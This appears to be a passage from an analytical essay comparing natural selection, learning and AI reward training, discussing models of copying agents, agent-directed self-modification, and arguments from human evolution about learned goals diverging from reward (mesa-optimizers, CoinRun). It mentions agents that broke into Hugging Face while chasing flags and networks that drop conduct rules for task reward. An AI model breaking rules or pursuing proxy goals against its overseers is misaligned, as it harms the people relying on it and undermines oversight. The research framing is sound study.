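Even if natural gradient training and the replicator equation have the same mathematics, learning and natural selection may not be the same process. Frank's law covers both, along with Newton's method of optimization, but as Frank acknowledges, it only divides change into parts. It defines the relative success of a type as the factor by which its share changes. If something stops high-performing types from spreading, their recorded success is lower and the equation still holds.

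The law's matrix M can also stand for things that one would have to manipulate in different ways. In a breeding population, M is the covariance of the animals' traits, which a breeder could change by bringing in new stock. In Newton's method, M comes from the curvature of the function that the program is optimizing, so one changes M by changing the function.

An appendix by Brennan and colleagues compares a single agent that learns with a large population whose members never learn. After n occasions, k of which rewarded a certain action, the learner takes that action with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). Each member of the population has a fixed probability of taking the action, and these probabilities start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. Only members that take the rewarded action leave copies. Brennan and colleagues show that the population's average probability follows the same formula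 as the learner's. If the action was rewarded on 8 of 10 occasions, both probabilities are 9/12, or 75 per cent.

If we now make copying random, the population's average stays at about 50 per cent, because only selective copying was raising it, while the learner, which doesn't depend on copying, still reaches 75. If we instead stop the learner from updating its count, it stays at 50 and the population is unaffected. We therefore can't tell from an equation that fits both systems which intervention would change the result. The systems also differ at the level of individuals. Every instance of the learner has a probability of 75 per cent, but members of the population vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

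The match is still useful because anything that follows from the equation alone is true of both systems. This lets Brennan and colleagues apply a theorem about investment portfolios. It implies that, for any sequence of rewards, the logarithm of the total growth is at most log(n + 1) below the logarithm of the growth that the best fixed probability would have achieved.

### Copies that share their luck

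Brennan and colleagues use this framework to ask what copying would favour when an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent. Within a generation, the same action is rewarded for every copy. Copies that took that action leave m copies each, and the rest leave none.

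An individual copy does best by always choosing the task. If every copy does so, though, the whole line dies out the first time that conduct earns the reward. When a share f of the copies takes the task action, the line grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation, so its average logarithmic growth is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

A line grows fastest in the long run when f, the share of its copies that choose the task, is 0.8, the frequency with which the task earns the reward. A copy in such a line earns the reward only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always chooses the task. But after 100 generations the line will typically be about 85 times as large as one that started at the same size and sends 90 per cent of its copies to the task.

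The result depends on all the copies facing the same draw. If each copy faced an independent draw with the same 80 to 20 odds, a large line would lose a predictable fraction every generation, and always choosing the task would be best. If the draw is common to all copies half of the time, the best share choosing the task is 0.88, and if it is common a tenth of the time, the best share is 0.97. Someone could therefore change what selection favours without changing any single copy's chance of earning the reward from either action. The correlation between copies' draws isn't a property of any single copy, so the model gives causalists who believe in population-level causes a cleaner example than frequency dependence does.

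The result also depends on two other assumptions, that copies which make the wrong choice leave no descendants and that the line is infinitely large. If those that break the rule leave even a tenth of their usual number, the best share for the task rises from 0.80 to 0.89. In a line of only 10 copies that each choose the task with probability 0.8, all 10 will choose it in about 11 per cent of generations. A fifth of those will be conduct generations, and the line will then die out.

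Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in 144 situations for 20,000 rounds to see whether learning would produce the same behaviour. In some situations people rewarded each action part of the time, and in 60 of them they never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, then chose each action with its predicted probability. Others learned by REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The researchers also varied whether a network trained only on its latest experience or on a record of all its experience so far.

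Only the predicting networks with a full record came close to matching the reward frequencies. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always choosing whichever action earned the reward more often, which is best for an individual but disastrous for a lineage whose members all succeed or fail together. The prediction about what copying favours may therefore mislead a company that wants to know what reinforcement learning does to a model. None of these networks left copies, so the experiment tested how they learn, not whether selection would have favoured those that matched the reward frequencies.

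The networks then went through a further 3,000 rounds, about 21 for each situation, in which only the task earned any reward. In the situations where people had never rewarded the task, the predicting networks with a full record then chose it 12 per cent of the time, while those without a record chose it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four exposures. The REINFORCE networks with a full record still chose conduct every time. All the networks received the same new reward, so the differences came from the training method and the record. Good conduct in familiar cases also did not reliably predict good conduct in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers raised the value of the task well beyond anything in training, the REINFORCE networks that had reliably chosen conduct switched to the task with a probability of 0.69 or 0.83, depending on whether they kept a record.

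Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little about real systems. Their agents can't ask for clarification or tamper with whatever judges them, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether language models match reward frequencies in this way. They do apply the model to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whose only measure of success was capturing a hidden piece of text called a flag. They argue that if only capturing flags had ever led to copying, selection would have pushed any adaptable policy towards the task at the expense of the rules. That is a large condition, and checking whether it held would require the history of how OpenAI trained those agents and which versions it kept.

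### Agents that direct their own variation

In biology, mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, but AI agents can propose changes to themselves and test them before adopting them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to the paper on socialization, compares three ways a population might adjust when the best probability of taking an action moves from 0.40 to 0.60. At the start, one member in 10,000 has the new best probability.

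- In the "Darwinian" version nobody learns, and the population improves only as the rare members multiply.
- In the "Lamarckian" version, the other members also close a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and pass the improvement on.
- In the "agent-directed" version, they first generate a variant that closes up to half of the gap, by a random amount, and then learn as before.

Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation as the growth a population loses by not behaving optimally. This loss fell to 1 per cent of its initial value after an average of 145 generations in the Darwinian version, 22 in the Lamarckian version and 6.2 in the agent-directed version. The agent-directed average fell to 3.9 generations when there were ten variants to choose from in each generation.

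The Lamarckian result is relevant to population-based training, where copies also inherit what the original learned. Near the best behaviour, lost growth is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1 per cent of its initial value when the gap shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size. Agents that close a tenth of the gap each generation reach this point in 22 generations without selection. The simulation copied agents by success throughout, but copying them at random would have taken almost the same number of generations. In the Darwinian version, random copying would on average have produced no improvement. So if a population improves while the program copies its best agents, an engineer can't tell from the improvement alone whether copying the best ones contributed anything.

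Lo and Zhao prove the ranking of the three versions only for cases in which learning is fast enough, which in this example means closing more than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation. At 5 per cent, selection alone would be faster than Lamarckian learning in the long run, although the rare members would still need time to multiply. The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, so it can't be evidence that agents would be good at improving themselves.

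Lo and Zhao drop that last assumption when they consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the evaluator's target is a probability of 0.70 when 0.60 is best. The agents then move toward 0.70, and generating more variants only gets them there sooner. The population eventually recovers, because copying in the model depends on real outcomes and not on the evaluator, so members that already have the right probability still leave more copies. With the numbers above and one variant per generation, this correction is about 18 times slower than the approach to the wrong target. For a long time, most of the population would have a disposition that came from the evaluator, even though selection on real outcomes was working against it.

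A neutral control is harder to design when agents propose their own changes. If the engineer makes the copying random, different agents survive, and they propose different changes in the next round. That difference is part of the effect if she wants to know what copying by score does overall. If she wants to exclude copying's influence on later proposals, she could record the changes proposed in the scored run and apply them in the same order in the random run. But some changes would then go to agents that would never have proposed them, and a weight change that is useful in one network may not be useful in another.

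## Judging arguments from human evolution

An engineer can run a population of agents again with different copying code. Nobody can run human evolution again, yet people often cite it as evidence about what reward training will do. Their argument goes like this:

1. Among our ancestors, natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants.
2. The humans who resulted want food, sex, friendship, status and children, but hardly any of them want to spread their genes for its own sake.
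3. Reward training is like natural selection in the relevant way, because both work from results and neither sets a system's goals directly.
4. Reward training may therefore produce systems whose goals differ from whatever earned the reward.

Arguments from human evolution conclude that an AI system's learned goals may differ from what its training selected for. "May" could mean that such a difference is possible or that it is likely. Some versions also propose a reason why it would arise.

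### From an analogy to a warning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches for good options, as a robot might compare several routes and take the one that scores best by some internal standard. They pointed out that this standard need not match the one its trainers used. In their comparison, evolution did the training and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. They did not rely on this comparison heavily, and in a footnote they called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

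They also suggested why the two standards might differ. A child who cared only about having descendants would see a reason not to stub her toe only if she worked out that the injury would slightly lower her chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning, because selection favoured ancestors who cared about a useful proxy for reproduction. This only works while the proxy stays reliably linked to the outcome, and it saves the most effort in complicated surroundings. Early humans also had no way to observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required the genome to encode an inborn concept of DNA.

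Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument from human evolution central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. Soares summarized the argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast by saying that a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, but led people to eat badly once they could make Oreos and Doritos. Better technology had turned a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them into a large one. *A lot of people want kids*, a supplement on the book's website, adds that sperm banks have to pay their donors. It also imagines a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery. It expects that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would show that they care about their children and not about their genes.

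Yudkowsky and Soares don't think training will reproduce human values. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the supplements, even a second run of evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly turn out differently. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to specify a whole brain indirectly. With so little space, genes for real friendliness may have been a compact way to make our ancestors look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's billions of weights, so the network has room for many patterns of friendly conversation with no friendliness behind them.

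That is a reasonable reply to anyone who hopes that training will produce human kindness by default. But the more training differs from evolution, the less we can learn about training from the human case. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they need only one similarity, that both processes blindly adjust a system's inner parts to get the required outward behaviour. This may be enough to show that goals *can* diverge from what was rewarded, but we can infer little from it about how often they will, or how far.

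### What biologists have changed, and what they infer

Biologists have learned some of what they know about selection by manipulating it. In 1976, John Endler moved about 200 guppies from a stretch of the Aripo River in Trinidad, where a large cichlid preyed on adults, to a tributary that had no guppies. The main predator there was a killifish that mostly ate small, young fish. Theory predicted that the guppies would evolve to mature later, because adults were now less likely to be eaten and maturing early was less of an advantage.

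Eleven years later, David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler compared the descendants with guppies from the original site. They raised both groups in the laboratory for two generations, so that any remaining difference would be inherited. Males from the transplanted line matured at about 58 days, compared with 49 days for males from the original site, and weighed about 76 milligrams instead of 68. A second transplant in another river produced a similar change in males within four years.

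This experiment altered the fish's surroundings and used the original population as a control, so it is good evidence that the new surroundings caused the change. It is less clear that the predators alone caused it. Streams with fewer dangerous predators tend to hold more guppies, with less food for each, so the move may have changed several causes at once. Adding the cichlid to only some streams, while keeping the number of guppies the same, would separate these causes.

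Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, which began in 1988, shows how consistently the same selection can produce the same result. Twelve populations started from nearly identical cells. Each day, the laboratory transfers 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. The laboratory also regularly freezes samples that can be revived later. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew on average about 1.7 times as fast as their revived ancestor when the two competed in the same flask.

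All twelve populations improved, but after about 31,000 generations one began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. The ability evolved again only in lines that began from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change, with no obvious connection to citrate, had made the ability easier to evolve. The outcome depended on the starting point as well as the selection, as it did when Qwen and Llama responded differently to the same random rewards.

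Age at maturity and growth on glucose are not goals, but an experiment on mice measured something closer to one. In the 1990s, Theodore Garland's laboratory bred four lines from the mice that ran most on an exercise wheel, and four control lines from mice chosen without regard to running. After ten generations, the selected lines ran about 75 per cent more than the controls. Selection had changed what the mice were inclined to do when left to themselves, and the control lines ruled out chance and laboratory life as explanations. But the mice came to do more of what the breeders selected for, whereas the argument from human evolution requires a case in which the animals ended up wanting something else.

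The argument from human evolution relies on inference about a single history to show that selection caused human wants. Humans plausibly like sweetness because sweet foods nourished their ancestors, and comparisons with other primates may support this explanation. But no one has tested it by raising a separate population of early humans where sweet fruits were poisonous. The premise about what people want today is easier to check, because researchers can ask people or watch what they do. Judging whether those wants depart from what selection favoured also requires deciding what selection favoured.

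### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala thinks the first premise misdescribes evolution. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding moths to be paler. One version of a gene makes moths pale and the other makes them dark. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, which leaves 36, 36 and 8 moths. The pale version's share rises from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent ((72 + 36)/160). If each breeding moth contributes a hundred eggs or sperm, each pale copy in the original population leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

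Those last two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness. Sotala holds that the same is true when birds do the choosing. Natural selection favours particular traits, and it may later favour their opposites. When some bacteria poison their rivals, selection favours making both the poison and an antidote. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the poison wastes energy, and once the poison has gone, making the antidote does too. When the bacteria are no longer immune, selection favours making the poison again.

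One can reply that a fixed reward rule also favours different behaviour at different times. A program that learns Go by playing copies of itself may win with a crude trick until its opponents learn to counter it, and then the same rule discourages the trick. Likewise, one could say that the bacteria were under constant selection for making poison when that helped them reproduce. Sotala's point is still useful because it replaces the vague question of whether humans pursue fitness with one that biologists can investigate, which is whether humans still pursue the particular things that helped their ancestors reproduce.

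Sotala thinks humans mostly still pursue what evolution shaped them to pursue. People want sex, but they also want to have children and look after them. They also limited their families long before the pill, including through infanticide and neglect. Foragers have long had smaller families than farmers, because children are a burden to foragers and an asset to farmers. In his view, humans evolved to weigh children against other things and are still doing so. He concludes that evolution may even be weak evidence that an AI would keep pursuing what it was trained to pursue, since its trainers can hold the target constant.

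Holding the target constant is not enough, however. The reward in CoinRun never changed, and the agent still learned to run past the coin. The food example also still holds under Sotala's account. Selection favoured a taste for sugar, and people still have it, but its effect on their health has changed because their surroundings have. Described this way, the human case is much like CoinRun, where the agent kept running right after doing so had stopped leading to the coin.

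It is harder to say how badly humans have departed from what selection favoured, because there is no agreed way to measure it. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence was a triumph by evolution's own standard, since it enormously increased our numbers. But natural selection concerns which variants spread *relative to others* in a population, and a species can grow while selection within it favours almost any trait. A 2026 essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects to the thought experiment about a treatment that replaces DNA. It argues that evolution requires traits to be inherited, whatever molecule carries them, so parents who pass on their traits by other means haven't abandoned reproduction in the relevant sense. This depends on whether the new machinery would also pass the traits on to grandchildren, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. A reader commenting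 on the essay observes that humans produce far more babies than they would by chance, and far fewer than they could. Whether to call that success or failure seems to be a matter of taste. In AI training, an engineer can at least read the code of the reward rule to see what it favours.

### Which gap does the human case show?

Natural selection acted on adult goals only indirectly, by changing which genes were common. Genes help to build a brain with certain inborn likes and dislikes, and the brain then learns for decades. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes therefore prefers to compare training to a person's lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, the adult corresponds to the trained system, and the engineers take the place of evolution.

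Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates that a person's brain makes 1.2 billion updates for each generation of evolution, assuming two updates a second and 20-year generations. No one trains language models this way, by running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the code.

Pope also denies that modern human behavior shows what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. If a robot that learned to seek the lamp over its dock follows the lamp when an engineer moves it, the robot has carried a goal into new surroundings. But if the engineer trains a second robot from scratch, with the same code, in a building full of lamps, any difference between the two robots' behavior shows only that their training differed. Pope argues that modern humans are like the second robot because each grew up in the modern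 world and learned from it.

He is right about much of what people want, but less so about sugar. Newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids, so this preference does come from our evolutionary past. In Byrnes's comparison, though, an inborn liking is part of the reward rule, not a learned goal. If the liking now leads people to eat badly, the equivalent mistake is an engineer writing a reward that suited one building but not another.

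The argument from human evolution tends to treat two gaps as one. The first is between reproductive success and people's inborn rewards, and the second is between those rewards and what adults come to want. People's liking for Oreos is an example of the first. Predicting whether an AI's learned goal will match its reward rule requires evidence about the second, which is why Pope considers learning within a lifetime much more informative than evolution. That evidence is not entirely reassuring, because what people learn to want can also differ from their inborn rewards. Most parents would refuse a drug that gave them constant bliss but made them forget their children, even if it stimulated their brains' reward systems more than family life ever could, because they have learned to care about their children and want to go on caring about them.

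Defenders of the original comparison can point out that some trained networks also learn. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, so training, like evolution, has produced something that itself learns. Byrnes acknowledges a version of this point about GPT-3, an early language model, but doubts that this is the right kind of learning to yield general intelligence. The two-level comparison also fits the Quake III agents better than it fits ordinary reward training, because the agents' internal rewards were subject to selection.

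One cause of the human divergence is probably missing from the training of language models. Since no early human had any idea of a gene, none could have wanted to spread genes, and selection can't favour a variation that never occurs. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution's "failure" to produce people with that goal tells us almost nothing about whether engineers will fail. A language model has read about rewards, tests and the aims of its developers before reward training begins, so it has the concepts it would need to share those aims. (It also has the concepts it would need to become one of Mallen's fitness-seekers.)

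### Culture as a separate cause

A monk learns celibacy from a religious tradition. His celibacy does not help him pass on his genes, and it does not show that selection produced a desire for celibacy. Humans inherit customs and ideas as well as genes, and many of their motives would be hard to understand without both. Culture is partly an effect of selection, because evolved brains make it possible, but it also influences motives independently, since neighbouring peoples with much the same genes can hold very different ideals.

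Anyone who says that evolution gave people a certain goal therefore has to separate these influences. Adoption helps a little, because a child raised by adoptive parents from another country learns their language and many of their customs but has her birth parents' genes. This comes close to changing the culture while holding the genes fixed, though agencies don't place children at random.

Pope gives culture a large role in human history. He says that humans pass on some of what they learn to the next generation, while other animals pass on none. He estimates that even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls this account misleading about evolutionary history. Pope's contrast between humans and other animals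 is certainly too sharp, since many young songbirds learn their songs from adults. But the disagreement is mostly about how suddenly human abilities grew, and it matters less for the origin of goals.

Pretraining data is the closest thing a language model has to culture. If a model got a goal from that data, much as a monk gets his from his tradition, the goal would be a poor example of a proxy that arose because it helped to earn reward.

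### Comparing the causal structures

| | Human evolution | Learning in one human life | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines success | Survival and reproduction in particular surroundings | Inborn rewards, such as pleasure and relief from pain | The reward rule |
| What changes as a result | How common each gene is | Connections in the brain | The network's weights |
| Starting point | An ancestral population | A newborn's brain | Usually a pretrained model |
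| What the next round inherits | Genes, and some culture | The same brain, with its memories and habits | The updated weights |
| Where the goal is | In adult brains, which genes shape only indirectly | In the adult brain | In the trained network |
| Available interventions | Breeding or moving other species, but nothing on human ancestors | Changes to food, teaching or drugs, within ethical limits | Replacing the reward rule and retraining from a saved copy |

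The first column has more steps between success and goals than the last. The environment affects which genes spread, genes affect the inborn rewards, and those rewards guide the learning that produces goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) places the body's set points in the middle of this chain. These are the levels of water, heat and so on that an animal has to keep within limits rather than maximize, so a thirsty animal gains a lot from its first drink but nothing from its tenth.

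Hamidi and Deacon argue that a single reward cannot fully represent some animals' goals. An animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk within the limit for survival may do best by choosing at random whether to forage, for example by going out half of the time. But when the aim is to maximize a single reward on average, some policy that involves no chance always does at least as well as any other, so no such reward can make random foraging better than every alternative. If they are right, human motives differ in form from the goal that a robot might acquire by earning a point each time it docks, and the human case may be a poor guide to how such a robot would behave when it could dock as often as it liked.

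The last row matters most for a causal claim. Engineers can replace a reward rule and retrain the system. Researchers can vary what living people learn from, but not the selection that shaped their inborn rewards, because it is over. Experiments on guppies, bacteria and mice show that various kinds of selection have effects, but they can't show which ancestral conditions gave people a given desire, or what people would have wanted under different conditions.

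### A possibility, a probability or a mechanism?

The human case does support the possibility that a process selecting only on results can produce creatures whose wants no longer lead to those results when their surroundings change. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. But experiments in CoinRun showed the same possibility in a trained AI system, so the point no longer depends on evolution.

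Human evolution is very weak evidence of how often learned goals diverge from what was selected for. Even if we treat it as a random draw from all the processes that resemble reward training, one divergence in one draw is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. And it wasn't a random draw, because people chose it as an example after they knew how it had turned out. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a similar complaint with a comparison to war. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, and that figure might help to predict the deaths in an unknown future war, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate the casualties of a war that observers can study directly. There are now enough experiments on trained systems that they should count for far more than an analogy.

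The proposed mechanism is more valuable because engineers can test it. If proxies arise because they save calculation, they should be more common when the rewarded outcome is hard to compute. An engineer could train robots in buildings where the dock's position follows from a long calculation and a lamp nearly always marks it, and give the robots the answer in half of the runs. Hubinger and colleagues would predict more lamp-seeking in the runs without the answer. They also expect that penalizing a network for long computations would encourage proxies, and the engineer could vary that penalty in the same way. If neither change affected how often the robots sought the lamp, the story of the child and her toe would be much less relevant to training, however well it describes children.

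Soares also uses the food example to claim that a small gap between goal and reward grows when a system gains new abilities. The CoinRun experiment didn't test this, since the agent had the same abilities before and after the coin moved. The engineer could test it by giving trained robots a gripper that can carry lamps. A robot that had learned to seek the lamp might take one to a convenient corner and stay there until its battery died. But a robot might also carry lamps around because it was bad at using the gripper, so she would need to give the same gripper to robots that had trained with lamps scattered around the building, for comparison.
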